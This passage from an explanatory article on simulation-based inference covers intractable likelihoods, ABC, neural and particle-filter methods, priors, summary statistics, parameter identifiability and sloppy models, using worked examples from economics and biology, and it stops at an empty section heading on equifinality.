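# Simulation-based inference for fitting forecasting simulators to data

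## Why some simulators cannot be fitted in the usual way

Simulation-based inference is a set of statistical methods for fitting computer simulations to data. Forecasters in epidemiology, ecology, climate science and economics often use a simulator, a program that takes parameter values (such as a transmission rate or the return on research spending), draws random numbers, and returns an artificial data set. Writing and running a simulator is usually easier than finding out which parameter values are consistent with what actually happened. The standard methods for doing that require the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under given parameters, and most simulators provide no way to compute it. Simulation-based inference estimates the parameters using only the simulator's runs. Many papers call the field likelihood-free inference, but Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe (2019),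 in *The frontier of simulation-based inference*, consider that name a bit of a misnomer because most of the methods estimate the likelihood in some way.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

*Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) uses a thrown ball as a simple example. The simulator takes one parameter, the angle of the throw, and returns the distance. The force is constant, but a random tailwind and measurement error mean that the same angle gives a different distance each time. The problem is to infer the angle of a throw from its measured distance, say 13 metres.

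The prior is the probability distribution over angles before anyone looks at the measurement; here it is a bell curve cut off at 0 and 90 degrees. The likelihood is the probability of getting 13 metres from a given angle. It is a function of the angle, because the 13 metres stay fixed while the angle varies. The posterior is the distribution over angles once the measurement has come in, and Bayes' rule builds it from the other two:

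p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) × p(θ) / p(x)

θ stands for the parameters and x for the data, so p(θ) is the prior, p(x | θ) the likelihood and p(θ | x) the posterior. The denominator p(x), called the evidence or marginal likelihood, is the likelihood averaged over the prior. It is the same for every θ and only makes the posterior add up to one. In the 13-metre throw, a low throw and a high throw both land at that distance while one in between goes too far, so the posterior has two peaks, and reporting a single best-fitting angle would hide one of them.

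Frequentist statisticians do not use a prior. They treat the parameters as fixed and ask how often a procedure would give the right answer if the experiment were repeated many times, but they still need the likelihood. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, recommend the Bayesian approach when there are only one or a few observations and some real prior knowledge. This is mostly the case when forecasting from history. Each year's output depends on the year before, so a century of figures does not provide a hundred independent measurements. Cranmer and colleagues point out that a time series generally has to count as one large observation.

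When the likelihood is a formula, fitting is routine. The standard method in Bayesian statistics is Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which a program proposes parameter values, multiplies the likelihood by the prior at each, and samples most often where the product is high. The method doesn't need p(x), because it only compares one parameter value with another, but it must calculate p(x | θ) at every θ it proposes, many thousands of times.

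### A hundred firms and 10¹³² histories

Suppose 100 firms form a known network of suppliers and customers, and a new technology comes on the market. In each of the next 20 years, a firm that has not yet adopted the technology does so with probability a + b × s, where s is the share of its network neighbours that already have it. The parameter a is the probability of adopting when no neighbours have the technology, and b measures the influence of neighbours. A program can simulate this by looping over firms and years, with at most 2,000 random draws, which takes a laptop only a moment. However, the statistical office publishes only the total number of new adopters each year.

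To fit a and b in the usual way, the modeller needs the probability of those 20 published totals. But the program's rules give probabilities for histories, that is, for complete lists of which firm adopted when. Each firm has 21 possible fates (one of the 20 years, or never), so there are 21¹⁰⁰ histories, about 10¹³². The probability of any one of them is easy: multiply together each firm's yearly chances of adopting or holding out. The likelihood is the sum of these probabilities over every history that adds up to the published totals:

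p(totals | a, b) = Σ p(history | a, b)

Dropping the histories that don't fit the totals hardly helps. If the totals are five new adopters every year, about 10¹¹⁶ histories remain. A computer that could add up a billion billion of them per second would need around 10⁹⁸ seconds to compute the likelihood for one pair of values of a and b. Only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds have passed since the Big Bang. Next year's adoptions depend only on who has adopted so far, so a programmer could organise the sum by sets of adopters instead of full histories. This would greatly reduce the work, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ such sets, about 10³⁰, which is still far too many to sum over.

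Neither the size of the model nor its randomness is to blame. If the office published each firm's adoption year, only one history would fit, and the likelihood would be a product of at most 2,000 factors. If every firm were a neighbour of every other, nobody's decision would depend on anything but the running total, and the likelihood would collapse into 20 textbook binomial probabilities. The trouble comes from firms influencing one another through a state of affairs that nobody recorded. Statisticians call such unrecorded quantities latent variables, and they call a likelihood intractable when nobody can carry out the sum over them (or the integral, if they are continuous) in any feasible time. In the general form that Cranmer and colleagues give, with z for everything random that happens inside the program,

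p(x | θ) = ∫ p(x, z | θ) dz,

an integral over every path the program could have taken on the way to its output. Even the thrown ball has one, over wind strengths, but with a single latent variable the integral is easy.

Published models have the same problem. Lintusaari, Gutmann and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamentals and Recent Developments in Approximate Bayesian Computation*, describe a model of tuberculosis in which hosts infect others, recover or die, and the pathogen mutates inside them, each at its own rate. The data are the sizes of the clusters of patients who carry the same strain. A vast number of transmission trees would produce the same clusters, and the likelihood is a sum over all of them. Models of contagion on a network are the most similar to the firms example. *Bayesian Inference of Spreading Processes on Networks* (2017) describes the likelihood of its epidemic model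 as too demanding to compute. Wang and Onnela (2023), in *Flexible Bayesian Inference on Partially Observed Epidemics*, model a disease on a known network where the only information about each person is a series of positive or negative tests, so the times of infection and recovery are missing.

Agent-based models, in which many households or firms follow rules and their interactions produce the totals, have many hidden states. Beaumont (2010), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation in Evolution and Ecology*, lists them among the standard cases where the likelihood is very hard to work out. Dyer, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models*, say economic models of this kind have been slow to be used in real decisions because their parameters are difficult to estimate.

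The usual way of fitting can also be impractical when the likelihood is known. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (Thiele, 2026) distinguishes likelihoods that nobody can evaluate from those that are known but take too much computation to use, typically because someone needs thousands of posteriors or needs one immediately.

### Running forward and conditioning on data

A modeller who draws a and b from assumed ranges, runs the simulator ten thousand times and plots the fan of outcomes has run it forward. The fan, which statisticians call the prior predictive distribution, reflects the simulator and the assumed ranges. If the modeller chose those ranges without consulting the adoption record, the record has not influenced the fan. Conditioning keeps the same simulator and ranges but reweights the inputs by how well they account for the data, and a forecast then starts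 from the reweighted inputs. Lintusaari and colleagues demonstrate the most literal way to do this, which is to draw an input from the prior, run the simulator, and discard the input unless the output equals the data exactly. They tried it on a tuberculosis outbreak of 20 hosts, deliberately simple enough that they could also calculate the exact posterior. Of 20 million runs, 40,000 matched, and the inputs from those runs reproduced the exact posterior very closely. Beaumont describes a "largely unremarked asymmetry" in science, in which one run of a program turns parameters into data but inferring parameters from data is a research problem. It is worth checking whether a simulated forecast has been conditioned on data, because forward runs and conditioned forecasts can look identical on a chart.

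### Two meanings of "calibration"

Modellers and forecasters use the word "calibration" for different things. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, use it to mean fitting a model to observed data by adjusting its parameters. People who score forecasts use it for a property of the forecasts. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004), in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, define a method as calibrated if events to which it assigns probability p happen with frequency p. A modeller can tune a simulator until it tracks the past closely and still issue 90% intervals that contain the true value only half the time. The literature on simulation-based inference uses both senses freely. Below, "calibration" means fitting parameters, and "coverage" means how often intervals of a stated probability contain the true value.

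### Four families of method

Waiting for an exact match would take too many runs for the 100 firms. Even if good values of a and b gave each year's total a one-in-six chance of matching once the earlier years had matched, all 20 totals would match in only about one run in 4 × 10¹⁵. Practical methods therefore relax or replace the requirement for an exact match.

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) accepts a parameter draw when the simulated data come close enough to the real data, with closeness usually judged on a few summary statistics such as a mean growth rate. Simulated method of moments and the related method of indirect inference search for the parameter values whose simulated averages, variances or regression coefficients best match those in the real data. Neural posterior estimation trains a neural network on simulated pairs of parameters and data so that it can return a posterior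 for any data set of the same kind. An emulator is a fast statistical approximation, with a stated error, of a simulator that is too slow to run many times.

### From 1984 to 2026

Two papers from 1984 contain most of the original idea. According to *Approximate Bayesian Computation*, Peter Diggle and Richard Gratton proposed laying a grid over the parameter space, running the simulator several times at each grid point to approximate the likelihood there, and smoothing the result. In the same year, Donald Rubin described drawing parameters, simulating data, and keeping the parameters if the simulated data equal the observed data. He used this scheme to explain what a posterior is, and Prangle notes in *Likelihood-free timeline* that Rubin did not offer it as a practical method. Other fields then developed their own methods. The timeline lists simulated moments in econometrics in 1989, GLUE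 in hydrology in 1992, and indirect inference in econometrics in 1993.

Population geneticists made approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) practical. They had DNA from living individuals and wanted to infer the history behind it, such as the time back to a common ancestor or the growth of a population, but nobody had observed the family tree connecting the two. Tavaré, Balding and colleagues turned to computation in their 1997 paper *Inferring coalescence times from DNA sequence data* because explicit formulae were mostly "either unavailable or unilluminating". Two years later, Jonathan Pritchard and colleagues reduced data from as many as 445 human Y chromosomes, each measured at eight sites, to three summary statistics, and kept the parameter values whose simulations came close to all three. Beaumont regards this as the first clear example of ABC, and in 2002 he and two colleagues published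 the paper that gave the method its name. Kennedy and O'Hagan's work on emulators dates from 2001. Particle physicists took another approach, closer to Diggle and Gratton's. They estimated the distribution of summary statistics from simulated collisions and used it as if it were the likelihood, a method on which the discovery of the Higgs boson relied.

Researchers began using neural networks for this problem in the 2010s. In 2016 George Papamakarios and Iain Murray trained one to predict the posterior directly from observations, and by the time a survey by Cranmer and colleagues appeared in a journal in 2020, other networks could estimate the likelihood or ratios of likelihoods. Cranmer and colleagues credit the field's new momentum to machine learning, to algorithms that choose the next simulator run where it should be most informative, and to methods that use information from inside the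 simulator. Researchers soon applied neural methods to economists' agent-based models too. Dyer and colleagues wrote that existing Bayesian methods for these models typically needed many hundreds of thousands of runs, and in their benchmarks neural methods gave more accurate posteriors from far fewer.

As of 2026, software is no longer the obstacle to simulation-based inference. With the Python package *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a user who has a simulator and has chosen the networks can train them with one line of code and plot a standard set of diagnostics with another. Thiele recommends neural posterior estimation as the default for most problems in astrophysics and cosmology, and says the critical difficulty in those fields is that people can run only a small number of simulations.

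Dax and colleagues are more worried about trust. They report wide adoption across the sciences, but most of the work has been on developing and adapting methods, and analyses that yield new scientific results are only beginning to appear and remain comparatively rare. They attribute this partly to the youth of the field and partly to two unsolved problems. The first is misspecification, where no parameter setting makes the simulator behave like the real process. A network trained only on simulated data can go badly wrong on real data unlike anything the simulator produces. The second, which they rank as the most important open challenge, is validation. Nearly every practical check is necessary but not sufficient, so a wrong posterior can pass it. This matters most where no other method can supply a reference answer, which is likely to be the case for anyone who turned to these methods because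 the likelihood was intractable.

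## Setting up the problem: likelihood check, priors and summary statistics

Before choosing any of these methods, a modeller should check that the likelihood is intractable, because some simulators that seem to rule out a likelihood-based fit turn out to allow one. Such a fit needs no summary statistics and no rule for what counts as a close match.

### Ways to get a likelihood after all

The easiest case is a simulator with a transition density, which is a formula for the probability of this year's data given last year's. If the data include everything that carries over from one year to the next, the likelihood is a product with one factor per year:

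p(x₁, x₂, x₃, … | θ) = p(x₁ | θ) × p(x₂ | x₁, θ) × p(x₃ | x₂, θ) × …

Some random-growth models of world output have such a formula, but agent-based models rarely do. *Bayesian Estimation of Economic Simulation Models Using Neural Networks* (Platt, 2019) mentions only a few exceptions.

When a simulator has hidden states, the simple product no longer works, but the likelihood can often still be estimated. *Sequential Monte Carlo algorithms for agent-based models of disease transmission* (2021) treats agent-based models as hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state moves forward one step at a time and the data are a partial observation of it. A particle filter can then estimate the likelihood. For the 100 firms, it would start 1,000 copies of the network ("particles") with no adopters and run each one forward one year. It would keep the copies whose number of new adopters equals the published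 total and record the fraction kept, say one in six. It would then refill the set to 1,000 by duplicating the kept copies at random, and repeat the process for each later year. The product of the 20 yearly fractions estimates the likelihood.

The filter takes only as much computation as 1,000 full runs, compared with the 4 × 10¹⁵ needed for a whole history to match, because it has to match just one total at a time. Repeated likelihood estimates at the same a and b would scatter by roughly 30%. This is tolerable because the estimates are unbiased, and *The impact of temporal sampling resolution on parameter inference* (2017) explains that Markov chain Monte Carlo still targets the correct posterior when such estimates replace the exact likelihood. However, the filter must be run again for every parameter value the chain proposes.

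According to *Assessment of Simulation-based Inference Methods for Stochastic Compartmental Models in Epidemiological Research* (2025), the basic particle filter needs a way to simulate the next state from the current one and a formula for the probability of an observation given the state. In practice, the user must also be able to stop the program, copy its entire state and restart it with new random numbers, which many closed programs don't allow. If the observation has no formula either, *Approximating Bayes in the 21st Century* (2021) describes a version that keeps the particles whose simulated observation is close to the real one. The filter fails when almost no particles match, as happens with poor parameter values or very detailed data. Particle methods can still fit models of a useful size. For example, *The Block-Correlated Pseudo Marginal Sampler for State Space Models* (2021) uses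 them to fit a non-linear, medium-scale macroeconomic model to US quarterly data from 1983 to 2007.

Differentiable simulators use automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to every operation in a program, to calculate how the output changes with each parameter. These gradients do not supply a likelihood, but they greatly reduce the computation needed to find good parameters. They require access to the source code and a smooth substitute for every discrete step. In one model adapted by Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*, each worker joins whichever firm offers the most. A small change in a parameter usually leaves that choice unchanged and occasionally flips it, so the ordinary derivative is useless. Using smooth substitutes, they fitted three well-known agent-based models more efficiently than was possible with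 equivalent gradient-free methods. The gradients became unreliable mainly when a model was far from its mean-field approximation, in which everyone responds to the average, as is often the case for networks of firms. *Large Population Models* (2025) reports a similar problem in a simulation of New York City, where yes-or-no decisions such as whether to isolate after exposure made the gradients so noisy that the fit was unstable.

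### The observation model

The observation model is the code that turns a simulated economy's true output into the kind of estimate a statistical office would publish. Leaving it out can distort a fit badly. Suppose true growth varies independently from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each published level of output has an independent error of 2%. An error in one year's level raises that year's measured growth and lowers the next year's, or the reverse. Measured growth then has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points and a correlation of −1/3 between neighbouring years. A simulator without measurement error could match those numbers only if its economy were much more volatile than the real one and high growth tended to be followed by low growth.

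The simulator should also produce annual averages if the record contains them. If output follows a random walk and the office publishes annual averages, the changes between averages have a correlation of about +0.25 from one year to the next, although the underlying changes have none. For missing years, the modeller should run the simulator through them and then delete the same years from its output. If the compilers of the record filled gaps by interpolation, the simulated series should be interpolated in the same way, since otherwise the straight lines in the record will bias the fit towards unusually smooth growth. Revisions mostly affect the latest figures, so recent simulated years need a larger error than old ones. This matters for the forecast because it starts from those figures.

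Many growth models are deterministic, so the modeller has to add the randomness, and measurement error alone is rarely enough. Warrington, Naderiparizi and Wood (2020), in *Coping With Simulators That Don't Always Return*, explain that adding noise to the state at each step lets a simulator account for variable data without excessive observation noise. The choice between the two has a large effect on forecasts. Independent yearly shocks of 2% to the state add up to a spread of about 10% after 25 years, while a 2% measurement error stays at 2%.

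### Priors and what they imply

Deistler and colleagues list earlier studies, physical laws and expert knowledge as sources for a prior, and note that many applications just use a uniform distribution between two bounds. They warn that a uniform prior is not neutral, because it depends on the scale used for the parameter. For example, a growth rate between 0.7% and 10% a year is equivalent to a doubling time between 99 and 7 years. A uniform prior on the rate gives a 54% probability of doubling in under 14 years, while a uniform prior on the doubling time gives less than 8%.

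The prior should be wide enough that some draws can reproduce the data, but not so wide that most runs go to parameter values that produce nothing like them. A prior predictive check tests this by running the simulator on draws from the prior and seeing whether the real record falls within the range of the results. For the 100 firms, uniform priors of 0 to 0.1 for a and 0 to 0.9 for b are less cautious than they look. At the midpoints of those ranges, if the network mixes well, about 95 firms have adopted after ten years, and a record of five adopters a year would be rare. Forecasters should also run the check past the end of the data before fitting, because parameter ranges that look reasonable one by one can jointly imply an economy that doubles every month by 2040.

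### Runs that crash

Some draws will crash the simulator, fail to converge or return infinite values. The Python package sbi, according to its help page *Can the algorithms deal with invalid data, e.g., NaN or inf?*, discards such runs by default. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to slow growth and explosive growth, and 80% of the explosive runs crash while none of the slow ones do. Then only one surviving run in six is explosive. A fan chart of the survivors reflects a prior of 17% on explosive growth, which nobody chose. In general, the survivors follow

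p(θ | valid) ∝ p(θ) × p(valid | θ).

The effect on the fit depends on the method. Suppose that 1% of all runs of each kind, including crashed ones, match the data. ABC counts equal numbers of matches for both kinds and returns a 50:50 posterior. Discarding crashed runs doesn't change this, because they could not have matched. Neural posterior estimation is unaffected for the same reason. But a method that learns the likelihood only from the runs that did not crash finds that 5% of the explosive ones match, multiplies this by the original prior, and makes explosive growth five times as probable as slow growth. *Variational methods* (2022) derives this bias, a factor of 1/p(valid | θ), and removes it with a second network that estimates the probability of a valid run. In the paper's model of a neural circuit in crabs, only 1% of draws from the prior gave valid output, so the correction was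 essential. Rerunning the simulator at the same parameters until it succeeds introduces the same bias.

This assumes that a crash reflects a real problem with the parameters, for example that they describe an economy that could not exist. If the cause is numerical overflow or a solver that failed to find a solution, a better program would have returned a history, and perhaps 5% of those histories would match as well. In that case the right answer is five to one, not 50:50, because the crashes have implicitly cut the prior on explosive growth from 50% to 17%. This is a serious risk in growth simulators, since overflow is most likely where growth accelerates fastest.

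The modeller should therefore save the parameters of every failed run, plot the failure rate against each parameter, and repair the numerical failures. If a region really is impossible, it is better to exclude it explicitly in the prior. *Conditioned Likelihoods Using Bifurcation Continuation in Inverse Modeling of Dynamical Systems* (2012) does this for a model of neurons, with a flat prior over the region where they fire and zero probability elsewhere. A classifier that predicts which parameters will fail can save computing time. *Calibration-guided data fusion* (2025) updates one after every run, and sbi's tutorial *Efficient handling of invalid simulation outputs* uses one to restrict the prior in a toy problem where half the draws fail. The modeller still has to decide whether the failures that the classifier avoids are numerical or come from a region that really is impossible.

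### Choosing summary statistics

A summary statistic S(x) is sufficient if it contains all the information in the data about the parameters, so that p(θ | S(x)) = p(θ | x) for any prior. For independent coin tosses, the number of heads is sufficient because the order of the tosses adds no information about the coin's bias. Deistler and colleagues mention the autocorrelation function as a sufficient summary for one standard class of linear time-series models, but sufficient summaries are generally unknown for complex simulators.

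Sufficiency always depends on the model. The mean growth rate of a series y over T years, in logarithms, is

(ln y_T − ln y_0) / T,

which uses only the first and last values. In a simulator with constant growth and independent normal shocks of known size, this number is sufficient for the growth rate. Once the simulator has a parameter for acceleration, it is nowhere near enough. Growth of 3% a year for 50 years multiplies output by 4.5, and so does growth that rises steadily from 1% to 5%. If both patterns continue for another 50 years, the steady economy grows by another factor of 4.5 and the accelerating one by a factor of 33. A fit based on the mean cannot distinguish between them. The data often can: the slope of growth against time is 0.08 points a year in the accelerating case, and with yearly shocks of 2 points its standard error is only about 0.02.

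Platt describes the choice of summaries in economics as entirely arbitrary, although the estimates depend critically on it. Dyer and colleagues give the mean, standard deviation and lag-1 autocorrelation (the correlation between neighbouring observations) as a typical set. For the level of a growing series, all three depend heavily on the length of the series. Adding dozens more summaries doesn't solve the problem, at least for ABC, because too few runs are accepted. Fearnhead and Prangle (2010), in *Constructing Summary Statistics for Approximate Bayesian Computation*, show that with a small tolerance h and d summaries, the share of accepted runs shrinks in proportion to hᵈ. With h = 0.1, hᵈ is one in 100 for two summaries and one in 10 billion for ten.

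They propose using one summary per parameter, its posterior mean E(θ | x). They prove that as the tolerance goes to zero, no other choice gives a smaller expected squared error. This is because ABC pools all data sets that share the same summary value, and pooling data sets with the same posterior mean leaves that mean unchanged.

The posterior mean cannot be calculated directly when the likelihood is intractable, so Fearnhead and Prangle estimate it. They use a rough pilot run to find the plausible region of parameter space, simulate many data sets there, and regress each parameter on the simulated data and on transformations such as squares. The fitted regression gives the summaries for a final ABC run. In a growth model, the regression for acceleration would give positive weights to late growth rates and negative weights to early ones, so the summary would measure the slope of the growth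 rates without the modeller having to specify it. In their examples, the method compared favourably with summaries from earlier studies.

The theorem covers only point estimates under squared error, so the rest of the posterior may be inaccurate. The thrown ball is an extreme case. If the prior is centred on 45 degrees and low and high throws mirror each other, the posterior mean is 45 degrees whatever the distance, and the summary discards the measurement completely. The regression is also only a linear approximation to the posterior mean, as *Discussions on Fernhead and Prangle (2012)* (2012) points out. A modeller can reduce the first problem by adding summaries for other functions of the parameters, including the quantity to be forecast. Neural networks can also learn summaries while they fit the posterior. Hand-picked summaries still have the advantage that they can leave out features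 the simulator is known to get wrong.

### One short series that never repeats

Platt tested estimation methods on series of 1,000 observations. Annual national accounts since 1950 have fewer than 80 observations and a trend, and there is only one world economy to observe. Some methods are unsuitable for such data. One is an earlier Bayesian method that Platt reviews, which treats the observations as independent draws around a stable level. It gave reasonable estimates in many tests, but it assigns the same likelihood to parameters that produce the same spread of values with different trends, and forecasters usually care about the trend.

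Simulation-based inference can be used on series without a stable level. The modeller can start each run in the first year of the record, stop it in the last, and calculate the summaries as for the real data. An autocorrelation estimated from 50 points is too low on average, but so is one from a simulated series of the same length, so the comparison remains fair. Separate growth rates for the early, middle and late parts of the record preserve the trend that an overall average would remove. If the state of the economy in the first year is uncertain, it needs a prior like any other unknown.

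Better summary statistics cannot make up for having only one history. If a 100-year record contains a single great boom, a standard 95% interval for how often such booms occur runs from about once in 4,000 years to once in 18 years.

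## What the data can determine: identifiability, equifinality and sloppy models

A single history gives a poor estimate of how often great booms occur, though a longer record would improve it. Some other parameters would stay undetermined however long the record was. Identifying both kinds of parameter before fitting is worthwhile, because a fitting program will return a value for every parameter, whether or not the data determine it.

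### Structural and practical identifiability

Every setting of the parameters implies a probability distribution for the data. *Think before you fit* (2025) defines a model as identifiable if different settings always imply different distributions. This is structural identifiability, which depends only on the simulator and on what is observed. If two settings imply the same distribution, no amount of the same kind of data can distinguish them.

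Suppose the modeller of the 100 firms adds a parameter c, the probability that a firm hears about the technology in a given year. A firm's yearly probability of adopting is now c × (a + b × s). Doubling c and halving both a and b leaves the probability of every history unchanged, so the adoption record can determine c × a and c × b but none of the three parameters separately. A survey of how many firms had heard of the technology would let the modeller separate them. Even in the original model, b would be unidentifiable if the office published only the first year's total, because no firm has an adopting neighbour in that year.

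Practical identifiability concerns whether a parameter can be estimated from the data at hand, with their noise and gaps. It has no agreed mathematical definition, as *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) notes. One definition, which *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models* (2024) cites, requires only that the parameter has a finite confidence interval. That is too lenient for forecasting, where the data should narrow the parameter enough to be useful. An interval from 0.1% to 40% for annual growth would meet this definition.

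Bayesian methods can hide a lack of identifiability, because a prior with bounds always produces a posterior with bounds. Comparing the posterior with the prior helps, but can also mislead. Suppose the data show only that c × a is 0.03, and the prior caps a at 0.1. Then c must be at least 0.3, so its posterior is narrower than its prior, but every value of c in the remaining range fits the data equally well.

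Software can test structural identifiability symbolically for models written as differential equations. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) lists some common mistakes, such as blaming the software for a parameter that the model leaves undetermined, or reusing a textbook result when the measurements are different. Modelers also have to repeat the analysis whenever the equations change. Agent-based models usually can't be written in the form these tools need, so their users have to use numerical tests.

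### Recovering known parameters

The simplest test is to choose parameter values, simulate a data set, and see whether the fitting method recovers them. *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* (Beven, 2005) traces such tests in hydrology back to at least 1971. The simulated data should have the same length, gaps and measurement errors as the real data, and the modeller should repeat the test for parameter values drawn from across the prior.

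If the test fails, the next step is to give the method a record 100 times as long, or 100 independent histories. If the method now succeeds, the real record is too short or too noisy. If it still fails, either the parameter is structurally unidentifiable or the fitting method is faulty. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the real fit will work, because the simulator is correct by construction in this test.

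### The Fisher information matrix

The Fisher information matrix measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the parameters move away from their true values. When the data are a curve y(t) plus independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, its entries are

F_ij = (1/σ²) × Σ (∂y(t)/∂θ_i) × (∂y(t)/∂θ_j),

summed over the observation times. The inverse of the matrix gives approximate variances and covariances for the estimates.

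Take a quantity made up of two decaying parts,

y(t) = exp(−k₁t) + exp(−k₂t),

with true rates k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 1.2, measured at t = 0.5, 1 and 2 with errors of standard deviation 1. The derivatives with respect to k₁ at the three times are −0.303, −0.368 and −0.271. For k₂ they are −0.274, −0.301 and −0.181. The two lists are almost proportional, so a small rise in one rate can be almost cancelled by a fall in the other. Multiplying and adding gives F₁₁ = 0.301, F₂₂ = 0.199 and F₁₂ = 0.243.

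The eigenvalues of this matrix are about 0.498 and 0.0014. Each corresponds to a combination of the parameters, and the standard error of that combination is one over the square root of the eigenvalue. The first combination, 0.78k₁ + 0.63k₂, is close to a sum and has a standard error of 1.4. The second, 0.63k₁ − 0.78k₂, is close to a difference and has a standard error of 27, about 19 times as large. Better instruments would shrink both standard errors but leave their ratio unchanged. Reducing the second standard error to 1.4 would require repeating the three measurements 364 times.

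The reason is that different rates can produce nearly the same values of y. If both rates were 1.095, y would differ from its true value by less than 0.0023 at all three times. Swapping k₁ and k₂ leaves the curve exactly the same, so the data can at best determine the pair of rates, but not which is which. The matrix does not show this structural problem because it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of one parameter setting.

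A simulator without a likelihood needs an estimate of the matrix. The modeller runs it many times with each parameter slightly raised and slightly lowered, and records how the average of each summary statistic changes. These changes form a matrix J, with one row per summary and one column per parameter. Further runs at the central values give the covariance matrix Σ of the summaries. If the summaries are roughly normal and Σ changes little with the parameters, then

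F ≈ Jᵀ Σ⁻¹ J.

Using the same random numbers for the runs with a parameter raised and lowered removes much of the noise from J. The remaining noise makes the parameters look better determined than they are, because a parameter with no effect will still seem to have a small one, and squaring it makes it positive. If the small eigenvalues keep falling as the number of runs grows, they are not yet reliable.

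Calculating this matrix often takes little computing time. Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models*, calculated a similar one for an agent-based model with 14 parameters. They needed two runs per parameter for each of 20 sets of random numbers, or 560 runs in total. With 30,000 time steps per run, this took about 45 minutes on a desktop processor.

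### Profile likelihoods and global sensitivity

To calculate a profile likelihood, the modeller fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and plots the best likelihood achieved. An approximate 95% interval contains every value at which twice the log-likelihood is within 3.84 of its maximum. A completely flat profile is a sign of structural non-identifiability. A profile that falls on one side but levels off within that margin on the other gives an interval that is unbounded on the level side.

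Suppose the three measurements of the decaying quantity lay exactly on the true curve, with known errors of 0.01. The profile interval for k₁ would run from about 0.84 to 1.44, while the Fisher matrix gives 0.67 to 1.33. The profile interval is correctly lopsided because it reflects the swapped solution. With errors of 1, as in the original example, the profile excludes no value of k₁ from zero to infinity. Without a likelihood, the modeller can instead profile a weighted distance between simulated and observed summaries, but the repeated refitting takes a lot of computing time if the simulator is slow.

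Global sensitivity analysis varies all the parameters at once across their prior ranges and divides the variance of an output among them. The first-order Sobol index of a parameter θ_i is

Var(E[output | θ_i]) / Var(output),

the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if θ_i were known. A total index adds the parameter's interactions with the others. If that is close to zero for every summary statistic, those summaries contain almost no information about the parameter. A high index doesn't prove the opposite. In the extended adoption model, a and c both have large effects on the record, which still cannot separate them.

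Forecasters should calculate the indices for the forecast as well as for the historical summaries, to find parameters that hardly affect the summaries but strongly affect the forecast. The priors on these parameters will largely determine the forecast.

### Sloppy models in biology

The two-rate example has only one loose combination. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 published models of biological systems such as daily rhythms, metabolism and cell signalling. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. For each model, the researchers calculated how much the simulated time courses changed when the parameters moved away from their published values, and found the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix.

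In all but one model, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the worst-determined combination of parameters was generally over a thousand times less certain than the best-determined one. The eigenvalues were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap separating important combinations from unimportant ones. They called such models "sloppy", and the well-determined combinations "stiff". Most combinations involved many parameters.

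More data of the same kind would not have solved the problem. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how uncertain the parameters would be if each model were correct and were fitted to 100 measurements per parameter, each with a 10% error. In most of the models, many parameters would still be uncertain by more than 100%. They used the same quadratic approximation as in the two-rate example, so the exact sizes of the largest uncertainties are unreliable, but there is little doubt that the data would constrain these parameters poorly.

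### Identification failures in macroeconomics

Economists found similar problems in dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which central banks use widely. In these models, households and firms plan ahead in an economy hit by random shocks. In *Back to Square One*, Canova and Sala (2009) studied the common practice of choosing parameters so that a model's responses to shocks match those estimated from data. They found that different parameter values often gave the same or nearly the same responses, and attributed most of the problem to how the economic parameters map to the coefficients of the solved model.

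Iskrev (2010), in *Local Identification in DSGE Models*, developed a test for exact failures. It takes the means, variances and autocovariances that a model implies and calculates their derivatives with respect to the parameters. If some combination of parameters leaves them all unchanged, the matrix of derivatives lacks full rank. The best-known application is to Smets and Wouters's model of the US economy, where how often firms reset their prices cannot be separated from the curvature of demand for their goods. Both affect inflation only through one coefficient, which is proportional to

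(1 − ξ)(1 − βξ) / (ξ × (1 + (φ − 1)ε)).

Here ξ is the share of firms that do not reset their price in a quarter, β is a discount factor close to 1, φ reflects fixed costs and ε is the curvature. With β = 0.99 and φ = 1.6, the coefficient is the same whether ε = 10 and firms reset prices about every three quarters, or ε = 0 and they reset them about every seven. The same problem arises for wages.

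Even a test of the solved model can miss some identification failures. Komunjer and Ng (2011), in *Dynamic Identification of Dynamic Stochastic General Equilibrium Models*, showed that two solutions with different coefficients can imply the same behaviour for everything economists observe. For the parameters to be identifiable, every parameter change must alter the coefficients, but this is not sufficient. Moving-average models, which come up under simulated moments, have a much simpler form of this ambiguity.

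Naumann-Woleske and colleagues extended the work on sloppiness to economics. They compared Mark-0, the 14-parameter agent-based model mentioned above in which firms hire, fire, set prices and go bankrupt, with a set of DSGE models that had 9 to 51 parameters. All the models were sloppy. In the DSGE models, the stiff combinations mostly described the random shocks, such as how long they last, and the deeper economic parameters had comparatively little influence. Mark-0 had two large eigenvalues, and most of the others were around 100,000 times smaller than the largest. Determining its sloppiest parameter combination as precisely as its stiffest would take about 100,000 times as much data, which they consider infeasible in macroeconomics.

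The calculation for Mark-0 ran for 30,000 time steps and discarded the first 10,000, but only the largest eigenvalues had stabilised. An economist with 300 quarters of data is in a much worse position. However, the matrix measures changes in the simulated series themselves, so it depends on which series the modeller includes.

### Equifinality and GLUE

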